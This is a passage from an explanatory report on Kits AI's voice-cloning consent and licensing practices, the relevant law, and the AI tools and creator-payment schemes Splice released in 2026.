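Kits also used to let users convert vocals directly from YouTube. Kits AI's *February 7, 2024 Kits.AI Product Update* (2024) announced conversion from YouTube Shorts, and according to a note added later, the YouTube feature ended on 1 October 2024. The company gave no reason there. Ending the feature made other people's recordings less convenient to use, but anyone who saves the audio another way can still upload it.

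### The artist licence of 2023

At its launch, Kits offered artist voices under a licence named "Personal Until Approved". Under Kits AI's *Kit Artist AI Model License Terms*, subscribers paid the artist nothing for non-commercial use, and the artist could refuse a commercial release for any reason. If the artist approved a release, they received a share of the revenue.

Under the licence, "personal" use included distributing and even broadcasting the result, as long as it was non-commercial. A fan could therefore post a song in the artist's voice before the artist had heard it.

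The artist could also object to some free songs. The terms banned hateful, fraudulent or obscene uses, among others, and let the artist decide what counted. Kits AI's *What are artist voices on Kits.AI?* described a broader power, saying artists could end the licence for any song "they disagree with at any time". The formal terms required a material breach, but artists had considerable room to claim one because they decided what was hateful.

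Artists had real control on paper, but they had to enforce it themselves. Arpeggi, as the company was then called, was not a party to the licence. An artist whose voice appeared in an unapproved release had to pursue the user personally, through arbitration if they could not settle, and pay their own lawyers. The user also promised to cover Arpeggi's costs if the song led to a claim.

Even so, they had a contract with every user of their voice. Contract law can restrict the use of a voice that copyright does not protect, but a singer has no contract with someone who uploads their voice without asking.

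In *A Word From Our Founders* (2024), Kits AI's founders admitted that the artist library had "challenges and shortcomings". Producers wanted royalty-free voices, which was hard to reconcile with artists approving every song and taking a share. By then, the founders were promoting Kits Earn, which lets singers submit clones of their voices to the library for payment, restrict access to them and opt out.

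### What does Kits AI check?

A singer who joins Kits Earn has to prove that the voice is theirs. According to Kits AI's *How do I verify my voice for Kits Earn*, the company asks for a recorded response and three sample outputs, which an employee reviews. To be paid, the singer must also open an account with the payment company Stripe. Kits AI's *How does Kits verify a voice* says the company accepts a voice only from the person it belongs to, so a producer cannot submit one on a singer's behalf. Singers may stay anonymous to the public, but Kits AI still asks them for the recording.

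The rule for private clones is much looser. Kits AI's *What can I do with the output of MODELS THAT I TRAINED* says users may release and sell songs made with their clones, "assuming" they have the rights to the training material. The company's Terms of Service require those rights, but the help page doesn't mention having to prove them.

The rule is also ambiguous about which rights a user needs. Suppose a producer paid a session singer for one chorus and owns the recording outright. The producer may honestly believe that owning the recording is enough, but the singer agreed to sing one chorus and may never have thought about a clone that could sing others.

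Kits AI's *Introducing Instant Voice Cloning* (2025) describes the steps from choosing a file to previewing the new voice, but doesn't mention the singer's permission. It suggests cloning a voice to "trial how any voice would sound on your track" and to test an idea "before bringing in a feature", meaning a guest singer, who may not yet know that the song exists.

In *Friend or Faux*, an article on the ethics of voice training, Kits AI calls consent one of the most fundamental issues and warns that people can exploit an unauthorised clone in harmful ways, but it still leaves the decision to the user.

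Other companies ask for more evidence of consent. OpenAI offers custom voices made from recordings only to eligible customers, who must supply a separate recording of the voice actor giving consent. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes that the speaker read a new sentence, naming the cloning model, directly into a microphone. This makes it harder to reuse an old interview as proof of consent. Hugging Face concedes that the method is "not foolproof", since a determined user could generate the sentence with another voice cloner.

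Kits AI could probably add a similar check without much new research. Its instant cloning system already turns a clip into numbers that describe the voice, and the company could use them to compare the consent recording with the upload. Comparing speech with singing would lead to mistakes because people sound different when they sing, but Kits AI could ask for a sung sentence instead. A singer could record one on a phone in less than a minute.

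Hand review would be less useful because an employee who hears an unfamiliar singer cannot tell whether the singer agreed. A company of Splice's size could afford it, though. At 50,000 clones a month and one minute each, the review would take about 830 hours a month, which is the work of about five full-time employees.

Users could presumably also get around a check on recordings by cloning a singer on a home computer and uploading the finished model. Kits AI's *Professional Voice Cloning*, a list of help articles, includes one on getting a .pth file "for voice model uploading", and RVC, a free voice conversion program, stores its models in that format. Kits AI would therefore also need to ask for consent when a user uploads a model.

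The best argument against stricter checks is that someone determined to copy a star can use RVC instead of Kits AI, while honest producers would face an extra step. But RVC, which is free, takes some skill and patience to set up. Kits AI advertises that its tool has "zero friction", which also helps people who would never have bothered with RVC.

### Removing a clone, before and after the sale

A singer in the Kits Earn programme can withdraw, but a singer whose voice another user has uploaded has no obvious way to have it removed. The articles in *Legal*, a section of Kits AI's help centre, explain what customers may do with their audio. Neither these nor the articles on professional cloning cover consent or the removal of an unauthorised clone. The singer can send a general support request.

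Under US copyright law, a website that hosts its users' files can avoid damages for their infringements if it meets several conditions, including removing a file when the copyright owner complains. The owner of a recording could therefore also complain to get an uploaded vocal removed. It is less clear whether a complaint would cover the voice model, which may not contain a copy of the recording. If the file is private, the owner would first have to discover it.

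Users can share the voice clones they make, and edited versions "can be shared and used by anyone", according to Kits AI's *Can I edit any voice with the Kits Voice Editor*. Deleting the original clone may therefore not stop others from using the singer's voice.

The sale to Splice does not seem to have changed any of this. Neither company announced new cloning rules when Music Business Worldwide reported the deal. Seven months later, in August 2026, Kits AI still invited users in *Realistic AI Voice Cloning* to "import audio files of your choice".

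Splice's terms prohibit users from violating other people's rights, and Splice can close the account of a user who infringes them. The terms cover the websites of Splice and its subsidiaries, which might now include Kits, but the September 2025 version predates the sale and does not mention voice cloning. A subscriber who clones a voice from a Splice sample would break Splice's ban on training AI with its samples, even though Splice now owns Kits.

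### What does the law protect?

Copyright in a recording covers the sounds on it, not the singer's timbre. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act expressly allows a new recording that imitates an old one, provided it contains none of the original sounds. Congress wrote that rule with human imitators in mind, but in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a 2025 case brought by two voice actors, a federal judge in New York applied it to AI clones and rejected the claim that the clones' output infringed copyright in the actors' recordings.

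In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", the song that made voice cloning famous. It imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, who both recorded for Universal. Universal had the song taken down, but its copyright complaint to YouTube reportedly concerned a short sample of another producer's spoken tag rather than the imitated voices.

#### Rights of publicity and the ELVIS Act

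Singers in the United States rely instead on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. It comes from state law and varies considerably between states. The leading case on voices is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler for a commercial, and when she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that it was unlawful to deliberately imitate a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency.

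*Midler* helps stars more than session singers, because it requires a widely known voice. It also concerned an advertisement, and courts give songs more protection as free expression, so a Californian singer would have a weaker case against an imitation on an album. Singers usually sue the person who uses the imitation, but a toolmaker can be sued too. In the *Lovo* case, the voice company had made and sold the clones itself, and the judge let the actors' claims under New York's privacy and consumer protection laws go ahead.

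Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, protects everyone's voice and covers simulations as well as real recordings. A user is liable for making someone's voice available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise it. A toolmaker is liable if the tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. The Act also lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist it has signed to an exclusive contract.

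Kits AI has a good defence to a claim that it is liable for supplying a cloning tool, because most of its features have obvious lawful uses. A model trained on one star is harder to defend because its main purpose is to imitate that star. A user who trains such a model and shares it with other users might be liable for supplying it, even without releasing a song.

#### The NO FAKES Act

There is no equivalent federal right yet, but the NO FAKES Act would create one. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. The full Senate and the House would still have to pass it. The bill would give everyone control over digital replicas of their own voice and appearance, and make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised replicas.

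Under the bill, a platform's liability would depend on whether it knew that the person had not agreed, according to Piracy Monitor's *US bi partisan support for AI deepfakes bill to protect intellectual property*. The 2025 version had a separate test for tools, which covered only those primarily designed or marketed to imitate specific people without permission. If Congress keeps that test, it probably would not cover Kits AI. The bill would also block future state laws on digital replicas.

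The Senate Judiciary Committee's vote for the NO FAKES Act was unanimous, but some senators had reservations. *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm Cogent Strategies, reports that Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns, while Alex Padilla pointed to the burden on platforms. The sponsors had already added free-speech safeguards and exemptions for libraries, archives and research institutions in May, according to Rep. Salazar's office (*Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimous*).

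#### India and China

Courts in India and China have been more willing to blame the toolmaker. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh an interim order against companies that offered AI versions of his voice. The judge reasoned that supplying a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without the celebrity's permission violates the celebrity's rights. Singh's complaint concerned the same kind of technology that Kits AI sells, though the order is not a final judgment.

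In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court decided a case similar to the session singer's. A media company owned recordings by a voice actor and gave them to a software company, which used them to build a synthetic voice. The court held that owning the recordings did not give the media company the right to license her voice for AI, and ordered the two companies to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000.

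### Thirty seconds of a well-known singer

Suppose a producer uses Kits AI's vocal remover to isolate the vocal from a hit record, then uploads 30 seconds of it to Instant Voice Cloning without permission from the singer or the label.

The upload itself breaks Kits AI's rules, and the producer gets no valid licence for any vocals made with the clone. No step in the published process would detect this. The producer chooses the file, previews the voice and can start converting, and the singer receives no notice. Requiring a recording of the singer giving consent would stop most producers, because they could not get the singer to make one.

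The upload also copies part of the label's recording, so the label could sue the producer. The producer could argue that the copying was fair use, but the courts have not yet settled that question for music. The label is unlikely to learn of a private upload.

If the producer only uses the clone for a demo and plays it to the singer's manager, the singer has little legal protection. The ELVIS Act mainly covers public and commercial uses. The NO FAKES Act might cover the demo if it makes creating a replica illegal in itself, as Donaldson's summary suggests. Many singers would care less about a demo than a release, though some would object to hearing their voice sing words they had never seen.

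Once the producer releases the song, the singer has a strong claim under the ELVIS Act, because the producer knows that the singer did not agree. This is true even if the producer never mentions the singer's name, though using the name to promote the song would worsen the producer's position. If the singer has an exclusive contract with Universal, Universal could itself sue the producer, who is a customer of Kits AI, a subsidiary of Universal's partner Splice.

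Streaming services would probably offer the quickest remedy. Spotify, for example, announced in September 2025 that it would remove music that imitates an artist's voice without permission. But removing a song would not delete the clone from Kits, which could still be used to make other songs.

Kits AI would be harder to sue than the producer. It prohibits such uploads, its tool has many lawful uses, and it could truthfully say that it did not know about this upload. It could no longer say that once the singer wrote to the company and identified the clone. If Kits AI then left the clone online, the label would have a better argument that the company was helping the producer infringe. Kits AI would also risk liability under the NO FAKES Act if Congress passes it.

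## What has Splice released since the two deals?

Between April and November 2026, Splice released Variations, which generates new versions of a sample; Craft, which turns a sample into a playable instrument; and Splice Create, a full digital audio workstation. Splice also promised a tool called Magic Fit for the summer, but apparently had not released it by late November. Neither Splice's list of releases nor the launch coverage credits any of these products to Kits AI's models or the agreement with Universal.

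### Variations

On 3 April 2026 Splice opened a public test of the Splice Sounds plug-in, which lets producers search Splice's library from inside any major DAW. They can search in plain language, using phrases such as "punchy kicks". Splice also introduced Variations in the plug-in.

The producer picks a sample from the catalogue and spends a credit to license it. The software then generates five variations, by default in the key and tempo of the producer's project. Listening to them is free, but each one used costs another credit, so the first variation of a new sample costs two credits in total. Splice illustrates this with five horn loops, each 16 seconds long at 120 beats per minute.

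Producers could already change a sample's key and tempo with ordinary software. Moving a loop from A minor to C minor raises every note by three semitones, and slowing it down lengthens every note by the same proportion. The tune stays the same, but large changes often leave audible faults called artefacts.

Variations can change the notes themselves. The producer can choose a scale, give some notes more weight than others, and set how closely the result follows those weights. Splice later added the tool to Ableton Live 12.4, where the producer can also adjust harmonic and rhythmic complexity, according to Splice's *How to use Variations in Ableton 12.4+*. Splice promises results with no artefacts, but there appears to be no independent test of that.

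Splice presents the tool partly as a way to avoid recognisable sounds. If Justin Bieber's producers had been able to vary Laxcity's melody, for example, "Running Over" might have sounded less like Asher Monroe's "Synergy". But a variation keeps what Splice calls the original's "core characteristics", so two subscribers who start from the same loop may still end up with similar music.

Splice says it trained Variations on "licensed, royalty-free content" and not on users' projects. That content could come from Splice's own catalogue, other companies' libraries or both. The description also leaves open whether the people who made the recordings knew that Splice would train a model on their work.

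AI Musicpreneur (2026), a small trade blog, raised a similar objection. Splice pays the original sample's maker when a producer uses a credit to license a variation, but the launch material did not mention whether sample makers could choose whether to take part. According to the blog, Splice's existing terms probably already allowed this use, in which case the makers' consent was only implied. Someone who sold Splice a guitar loop in 2018 was unlikely to have expected its use with a generative model.

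The blog wrongly describes Fairly Trained as requiring creators' informed consent. Fairly Trained accepts a licence from whoever holds the rights, so Splice could meet its standard without asking each musician again. Meeting the standard would therefore do little to address the blog's main complaint.

Splice does not appear to have replied. The closest it has come is a general statement that creators must be "included in the process and compensated", which does not promise a right to refuse. The sample makers quoted at the launch were positive, but Splice chose them. In a Splice press release relayed by Music Business Worldwide, Ms Mavy, founder of the sample label Afroplug, said the payments create "more ways for us to earn".

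Version 0.9.0 of the plug-in made it less certain that a sample maker gets paid for each variation. According to Splice, producers can now make variations of a file from their own computer or of audio recorded from the DAW. Splice's FAQ still describes variations as built on licensed Splice samples. If both descriptions are accurate, the FAQ covers only variations of catalogue sounds, and there is no Splice sample maker to pay when a producer varies their own file. A producer could also load a loop copied from someone else's record, which creates the same permission problem as uploading a stranger's voice to Kits AI.

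### Claude and ElevenLabs

On 28 April Splice added support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI assistants use outside software and data. Splice calls the release a "Splice x Claude" integration, after Anthropic's assistant. A user can presumably describe a sound to Claude and get matching samples from Splice's library. This extends Splice's search tools to other programs, and there is no sign that it generates audio.

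Splice announced its partnership with ElevenLabs on 19 May 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide. ElevenLabs supplies "foundational" music models, which are large general-purpose models that Splice can use to build more specialised tools. ElevenLabs already has its own song generator, Eleven Music, which Interspace Music's *Splice and ElevenLabs Partner to Develop New AI-Powered Tools* compares to Suno. The companies promised the new tools for later in 2026 but did not describe them. Splice's list of releases, which ends with Splice Create in November, does not mention ElevenLabs.

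Some of the training data for ElevenLabs' music models is probably licensed. When the company launched Eleven Music in August 2025, it had agreements with the music publisher Kobalt and with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. These agreements do not show that all of the data was licensed, or which model Splice will use. ElevenLabs' later licence from Universal is for a fan platform, so it is not evidence that Splice's tools will use Universal's recordings.

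In May, Splice and ElevenLabs said they shared a commitment to "respect and fair compensation for artists". To check that, a customer would need to know whose music ElevenLabs trained on and how it paid them. Splice's own promise to train only on sounds it has the rights to use doesn't provide this information, because ElevenLabs did the training.

Splice has said little about why it wanted an outside model four months after buying Kits AI, beyond Srivastava's remark about access to "powerful models". The most likely reason is that the two companies' models have different uses. Kits AI specialises in singing, while a general music model can also produce drums, strings or a whole arrangement. Training a general model takes a large collection of recordings and a lot of computing. ElevenLabs raised $500 million in February 2026, about what investors thought Splice was worth in 2021.

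This explanation is incomplete, because Splice had already released Variations by then and could generate instrumental audio without ElevenLabs. It may have wanted better sound, longer passages, or music generated from a written description alone. Generating music from text would fit poorly with how Splice pays people. A variation is based on an existing sample, so Splice can pay that sample's maker. If a producer types "warm jazz guitar" and a model generates audio from only those words, Splice has no obvious person to pay. It could avoid this problem by using ElevenLabs' models only to alter its own samples.

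### Craft

Craft is part of Splice INSTRUMENT, the virtual instrument Splice launched in October 2025. A producer picks a loop from their Splice library, and Craft turns it into an instrument they can play from a keyboard, with several versions to choose from. In Splice's demonstration video, the producer Devon Johnson turns a flute loop into a playable flute.

A conventional sampler can also spread a recording across a keyboard by playing it faster for high notes and slower for low ones. This works tolerably for a single note, although at double speed the note rises an octave, lasts half as long, and sounds thin and unnatural. It works badly for a loop, because each key plays the entire phrase instead of one note.

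Craft therefore has to work out how single notes on that flute would sound, including notes the player never recorded. Splice's research page describes a prototype called Play that makes a "multi-sample playable preset inspired by the original instrument". The word "inspired" suggests the software generates new notes instead of cutting existing ones out of the loop. Craft is probably the finished version of Play, though Splice has not said so.

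Craft's release date is unclear. Find Your Sounds' *Splice Extends its Creator Compensation Model with New Generative AI Tools* (2026), which reproduces Splice's press release of 15 April, describes Craft as available immediately. Splice's list of releases first mentions Craft on 15 July, in an update that also added more than 20 Spitfire Audio libraries, including a 60-piece orchestra and a 50-voice choir. Splice may have released Craft to a limited group in April and to everyone else in July.

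Craft also works on voices. Splice suggests using it on a "vocal chop", a short fragment cut from a sung phrase. The producer can then play a new melody in something like that singer's voice, though presumably without new words. Of all Splice's new tools, this is the most similar to what Kits AI does. A singer who sold Splice one phrase may not have expected it to be used this way.

### What happened to Magic Fit?

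Splice announced Magic Fit on 15 April together with Variations and Craft. It was supposed to adapt any Splice sound to the harmony and rhythm of the producer's session. MusicRadar's *Splice launches generative AI tools that fairly compensate sample creators* also reported that Magic Fit would launch in the summer.

A loop can match a song's key and tempo and still clash with its chords. Suppose a song and a piano loop are both in C major. In the third bar, the song moves to a G major chord (G, B and D), while the loop stays on C major (C, E and G). The loop's C then clashes with the song's B, one semitone below. Moving the whole loop up or down would create clashes in the other bars, so Magic Fit would have to change only certain notes in the third bar.

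Splice almost certainly did not release Magic Fit on schedule. Splice's list of releases doesn't include it, and the company's product history lists only Variations and Craft for 2026. On 23 November the help page for Variations still described features called "Blend" and "Fit" as coming soon. "Fit" is very probably Magic Fit, and "Blend" may be another prototype from the research page, Transform, which combines the timbre of one loop with the structure of another.

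Splice has not given a public reason for the delay. Other tools already do part of the job. The Sounds plug-in can automatically match a sample to the project's key and tempo, and Splice advertises Variations as a way to make a sample match a chord progression. With Variations, the producer still has to try five results to see whether any of them fits.

### Splice Create and Rheo

Splice released Splice Create on 5 November 2026 as a test version for Mac, with Windows and web versions to follow. It is a complete DAW that includes effects, Splice's library and instruments from Splice INSTRUMENT. It also runs plug-ins from other companies. According to Synthtopia, the Create Pro plan has an introductory price of $9.99 a month. It is unclear how long that price will last or how many sample downloads the plan includes.

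The DAW's AI assistant, Rheo, helps users choose sounds, use production techniques and operate the program. Synthtopia calls its help "context-aware", which presumably means Rheo takes the open project into account. Splice's research page earlier listed a prototype "Creative Assistant" that offered creative and technical guidance, and Rheo may have developed from it.

Producers can hand over routine work by typing or speaking commands. Point Mode teaches them to do the work themselves by guiding them through the interface one step at a time.

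Splice Create has MIDI tools that generate drum patterns, melodies, basslines and chord progressions. Audio-to-MIDI transcription turns a recording into notes, so a producer could play a line on a guitar and have a synthesiser play it back. The program also includes stem separation and sample variations.

The generated parts are MIDI, so the producer can edit them note by note. The producer still chooses the instrument and decides where each part goes, so the tool does much less than a song generator. But a producer who accepts the suggested drums, bass, chords and melody has composed very little of the music.

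Splice says on its AI page, "Every tool we ship starts with sounds made by real people". That is true of Variations and Craft, which both need a sample, but it may not be true of the MIDI tools. A generated chord progression contains no sound until an instrument plays it, and it may not come from any particular musician's work. Splice sells MIDI files and could have trained the tools on those, but Synthtopia does not describe the tools' training data.

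A producer can export a Splice Create project as audio and continue in another DAW. If audio is the only export option, the notes become fixed recordings that are hard to edit. That would give producers who start in Splice Create a reason to finish there.

No independent outlet appears to have published a hands-on review of Splice Create in the product's first month. Synthtopia's article describes the features without testing them, so it is hard to know how often Rheo's results match a request or whether the generated parts are any good.

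#### The earlier Create

Splice had already used the name Create for a tool that began as CoSo and matches loops from its library. Splice now usually calls the tool Create Mode and describes it as a way to layer loops in a browser without a DAW. The combinations it makes are called Stacks.

From June 2024, Create Mode users could begin a Stack with their own loop, and from March 2025 they could use Splice Mic to record vocals over a Stack on a phone. Splice counts more than 28 million Stacks. Create Mode was for sketching ideas from loops, so producers had to move a song to a DAW to arrange and mix it. With Splice Create, Splice offers its own DAW for the first time.

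### Has either deal reached a product?

Splice may be using Kits AI's models in its software, but neither company has confirmed it. Synthtopia's feature list for Splice Create includes no voice conversion, voice cloning or generated singing, and Kits AI remains a separate service. The only clear overlap is stem separation, which is too common a feature to show that Splice used Kits AI's version.

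The purchase of Kits AI probably contributed little to Variations. Splice released Variations only ten weeks after the purchase, and Splice's own research team had shown a prototype of it. When Splice announced the April tools, it quoted Alejandro Koretzky, its head of applied AI research, rather than the Dhillon brothers.

Two of the releases may be connected to the Universal deal. In December 2025, the companies proposed AI-powered virtual instruments and a way for artists to bring their own sounds into Splice's AI tools. Craft fits the first fairly well. The Sounds plug-in fits the second, now that users can load their own audio and make variations of it.

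But Splice had good reasons to build both tools even without the Universal partnership. Craft gives subscribers a new use for samples they have already paid for, and letting users load their own audio is standard in music software. Both tools are open to ordinary subscribers, and the companies have not named a Universal artist who helped design either. Splice tests new tools through Soundcheck, an early-access programme open to musicians regardless of label.

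## How are singers and sample makers paid?

Music companies pay singers and sample makers in four main ways: a fee for recordings used to train a model, a rate for each minute of audio that users download in a singer's voice, a rate for each downloaded sample, and a share of what a released song earns.

| Arrangement | Who uses it | Published rate | If the song is a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for training recordings | Kits AI, for voices it commissions | None | No extra payment announced |
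| Payment per downloaded minute | Kits AI, through Kits Earn | $0.20 | No extra payment |
| Payment per downloaded sample | Splice | None | No extra payment |
| Share of a song's income | Kits AI's artist voices of 2023 | Set by each artist | Payment grows with the song |

### What does Kits AI buy from a singer?

For the voices it commissions, Kits AI contacts session singers and studios, explains how training works and pays for the recordings under contract. It has not published a contract or a fee. For comparison, a SAG-AFTRA agreement on recordings used to build a general voice model requires the developer to pay performers at least the union's minimum session fee and contribute to their health and retirement plans (SAG-AFTRA, 2024).

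Kits AI wrote in April 2024 that it acquires "full rights" to the recordings, but it also tells customers that singers in its royalty-free library can opt out at any time. Both statements can be true, because the company may own the recordings outright while the singer keeps the right to withdraw her voice from the library. In the voice actor's case, the Beijing court held that owning a recording is separate from having permission to imitate the voice on it.

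The opt-out more likely covers both the commissioned singers and those who joined through Kits Earn, because Kits AI describes it as applying to the artists behind "each voice in the library". But it may have arrived with Kits Earn in June 2024 and cover only singers who joined that way, since their voices can also appear in the royalty-free library.

Kits AI doesn't explain what happens to a model it has already trained when a singer opts out. It could easily delete the singer's own voice model. Her influence is harder to remove from the pre-trained model, which was trained on many singers at once and is the starting point for every professional clone. The only sure way is to retrain that model without her recordings, and Kits AI has not promised to do that.

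When a singer leaves, songs that customers have already made with her voice almost certainly stay licensed. Kits AI assured users in 2024 that they keep full rights to their work "now and into the future". The singer can probably stop customers from making new vocals in her voice, but she can't withdraw the old ones, and her recordings may keep improving other people's voice clones.

### How much does Kits Earn pay?

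Kits Earn pays a singer for each minute of audio that another user makes with her verified voice clone and downloads. The programme opened on 11 June 2024 at $0.085 per downloaded minute, according to MusicRadar's *We're proud to offer the opportunity for artists to benefit from new*. By 21 August the rate was $0.20 on every subscription plan, as Kits AI's *Kits Creator Voice Library Payment Documentation* (2024) shows.

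The programme and the higher rate continued after the sale to Splice. In March 2026 Kits AI listed a rate of $0.20 under its newer plan names, and in June its website still had *Introduction*, a guide for singers who want to join. Neither company appears to have announced a change since.

| | At $0.085 a minute | At $0.20 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minutes pay | $85 | $200 |
| Minutes needed for $1,000 | 11,765 (196 hours) | 5,000 (83 hours) |
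| Minutes needed for the $10 minimum payout | 118 | 50 |

If a song has three minutes of singing, a singer now needs about 1,670 songs' worth of downloads to earn $1,000. Singers earn nothing from conversions that users listen to but don't download, or from their own downloads.

Kits AI's *How to* (2024) asks singers who want to join for 30 to 60 minutes of clean singing. It says that only premium subscribers can create a voice model, though other singers may contact the company. A singer would need 150 downloaded minutes to earn back one month of the $30 Producer plan, the cheapest with professional cloning in April 2026.

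Accepted voices are private by default. A singer can share hers by email with particular producers and still earn from their downloads, which could help if she is on tour and her producer wants to keep working. She would earn $2 for ten minutes of demo vocals, so she might do better to agree on a fee with the producer directly.

In *Introducing Kits Earn* (2024), Kits AI also invited anyone who owned "the rights to a vocalist besides yourself" to get in touch. The company therefore seems to have been willing to exempt labels or managers from its own-voice rule. It did not explain how the singer would share in the money.

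The rate is a substantial part of what Kits AI charges. A Starter subscriber pays $10 a month for 15 minutes of downloads. If all 15 used Kits Earn voices, the singers would receive $3, or 30%. On the Producer plan, they would receive up to $12 of the $30. On the unlimited Professional plan, they would receive the full $60 if a subscriber downloaded 300 minutes using Kits Earn voices. If Kits AI pays its commissioned singers a single fee, it therefore has a reason to steer heavy users towards their voices.

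A typical singer's earnings are unknown, because Kits AI does not appear to have published total or average payments or the number of singers in the programme. A rough calculation suggests the sums are small. Kits processed about 1.8 million minutes of vocals a month between October 2024 and January 2026. If 1% of that was downloaded audio in Kits Earn voices, all the singers together would have received $3,600 a month. The true share could be several times higher or lower.

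### How does Splice pay sample makers?

Splice pays a sample's maker when a subscriber downloads the sample. The payment is the same whether the subscriber releases a song with the sample or never uses it. Sabrina Carpenter's hit "Espresso" contains a guitar loop from a Splice pack. In *Splice CEO Kakul Srivastava on where to draw hard lines around AI*, a 2025 interview for The Verge, Srivastava told Patel that makers do not share in the "upside" of such a song.

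Splice had paid sample makers $15 million in total by March 2019 and $25 million by February 2020, according to Music Business Worldwide. It paid another $15 million in 2020. Srivastava said in the 2025 interview that payments were at an all-time high, but gave no figure. She also said that some makers earn "hundreds of thousands of dollars", which may well be true of the most successful but doesn't show what most makers earn.

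Splice has not published how much sample makers earn per download, but its prices give an idea of how much money there is to divide. Splice's *Everything you need to finish your next release* lists plans with about 100 downloads a month for $12.99 or about 200 for $19.99, which is 13 or 10 cents each. Unused credits raise the average revenue per download. Splice's yearly revenue of more than $100 million, divided by nearly 350 million downloads in 2024, comes to about 29 cents per download, though some of that revenue came from other products. A maker who received 5 cents per download, for example, would need 20,000 downloads to earn $1,000.

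To estimate their earnings, a sample maker would need to know:

- the payment per download, and whether it is a fixed amount or a share of a pool;
- how Splice counts downloads on plans that do not use credits;
- whether a variation pays exactly as much as an ordinary sample;
- how many downloads a similar pack usually gets;
- what share goes to the label that released the pack.

The label's share matters most to singers. Many packs come from sample labels. A label may pay a session singer once for the recording and keep the income from Splice, in which case the label is the "creator" that Splice pays.

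#### Payments for Variations

Splice pays the maker for the original sample and again for each variation the producer licenses. A producer who licenses a horn loop and three variations of it spends four credits, and the maker gets four payments. MusicRadar reported that Splice would compensate makers "equally" for variations, and Splice says the maker "gets paid another credit", so all four payments are probably the same size.

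Subscribers on Splice's Creator, Creator+ and Ableton Live plans spend no credits on variations, because Splice says these downloads are "unmetered". Splice promises in its FAQ to pay makers for each variation licensed "by spending a credit", but does not explain whether or how it pays them for unmetered ones. Splice already sells a $12.99 plan for the DAW Studio Pro on which ordinary samples need no credits, so it must have some way of paying makers for downloads without credits. It may divide part of each subscription among the makers whose sounds the subscriber used.

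Splice also promises that it "won't generate from anyone's work without paying them again". The payment rules for Variations do not quite meet this promise if it is taken literally. If the producer listens to all five variations and rejects them, the software has generated from the maker's work, but the maker receives only the original payment.

The payment rules for Craft are less clear. Splice's April press release, as reproduced by Find Your Sounds, was subtitled "With Variations and Craft, sample creators get paid for AI-generated outputs", but it described a second payment only for Variations. A producer who licenses one flute loop could apparently use Craft to play flute parts on a whole album, and the loop's maker might be paid only once.

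#### Could more downloads mean less money for each?

AI Musicpreneur warned that if Splice pays makers from a fixed pool, variations could reduce the payment per download. For example, if the pool were $1 million and subscribers downloaded 10 million samples, each download would pay 10 cents. If variations added 5 million downloads, each would pay 6.7 cents. A maker with 10,000 downloads and no variations would then earn $667 instead of $1,000, while a maker whose sounds people often vary could earn more.

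If Splice instead pays a fixed amount per credit, the rate does not fall, but makers still compete for each subscriber's limited credits. A producer who spends three credits on variations of one loop has three fewer for other people's loops. Makers as a group gain only if the producer would otherwise have left those credits unused. Many subscribers probably have credits to spare. At 100 credits a month each, 600,000 subscribers would have had 720 million a year, about twice the number of downloads in 2024.

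Srivastava told Patel that Splice does not accept AI-generated samples into its library, though artists may use AI tools in making their own. Without that rule, anyone could upload thousands of generated loops and take a share of the downloads from Splice's sample makers.

The Universal partnership may require a different way of paying. According to AI Musicpreneur, Srivastava told the 2026 HumanX conference that the partnership would include training on Universal's catalogue "the right way". The December 2025 announcement did not mention such training. As with audio generated from text alone, there would be no single sample maker to pay, and the companies have not explained how they would pay the performers.

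### A share of the song

In 2023, artists who offered their voices on Kits AI were entitled to a share of the income from any commercial release they approved. Each artist set the percentage, and the user had to enter the artist's details correctly when distributing the song, according to Kits AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the singer Grimes lets people use an AI version of her voice in return for 50% of the royalties.

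Some sample companies offer a share of a song's income too. Wavs' *How are royalty splits calculated* gives the example of a sample that plays for more than 90 seconds under one of the company's three licences. Its maker receives 15% of the song's publishing royalties and 15% of the artist's share of the recording income. If the song earned $1,000 in publishing and $4,000 from the recording, and the artist owned half of the recording, the sample maker would receive $450, with $150 from publishing and $300 from the recording. A Kits Earn singer would receive 60 cents for a three-minute vocal on the same song.

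But most downloads never end up in a song that earns $5,000. If one in 10,000 did and the rest earned nothing, the $450 would average 4.5 cents a download, which could be close to what Splice pays. A share is better for a maker who expects hits and can wait for the money. Payment by the download suits someone with hundreds of useful drum loops, and it doesn't require anyone to track songs or chase users for money.

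### New income or less work?

Kits AI argues that its technology should "supplement, not replace" creators, and that Kits Earn gives singers income they would not otherwise have. Michael Nash of Universal calls artist replacement a "false narrative", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Michael Nash takes aim at ‘false narrative of artist replacement’*. Both companies have a commercial interest in this view.

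Kits AI advertises itself as a way to replace session singers. Its *AI Singing Generator* offers to "eliminate the need for session vocalists" and invites producers to "say goodbye to auditions, studio time, and session vocalists". Even its guide for singers who might join Kits Earn gives the example of a producer who needs a female harmony and uses a clone "instead of locating, hiring, and bringing that person to a recording studio". This advertising shows that Kits AI expects producers to save money on singers, but it doesn't prove that producers have stopped hiring them.

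Most of the success stories come from the companies. Splice's *We're celebrating $10 million paid to artists* describes Krs., a Jamaican producer whose first pack earned four times his annual income in three months, and KARRA, a singer who was managing a sandwich shop when she made her first pack. These stories are good evidence that a sample library can change a musician's life, but they date from before Splice sold generated variations, and Splice chose them because they were exceptional.

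Whether Kits Earn leaves singers better off depends largely on how many downloads replace a paid session. If a session singer charges $200 for a song and a three-minute download pays 60 cents, she needs about 333 downloads to make up for one lost session. At those rates, singers as a group earn more only if fewer than about three in every thousand downloads replace a session.

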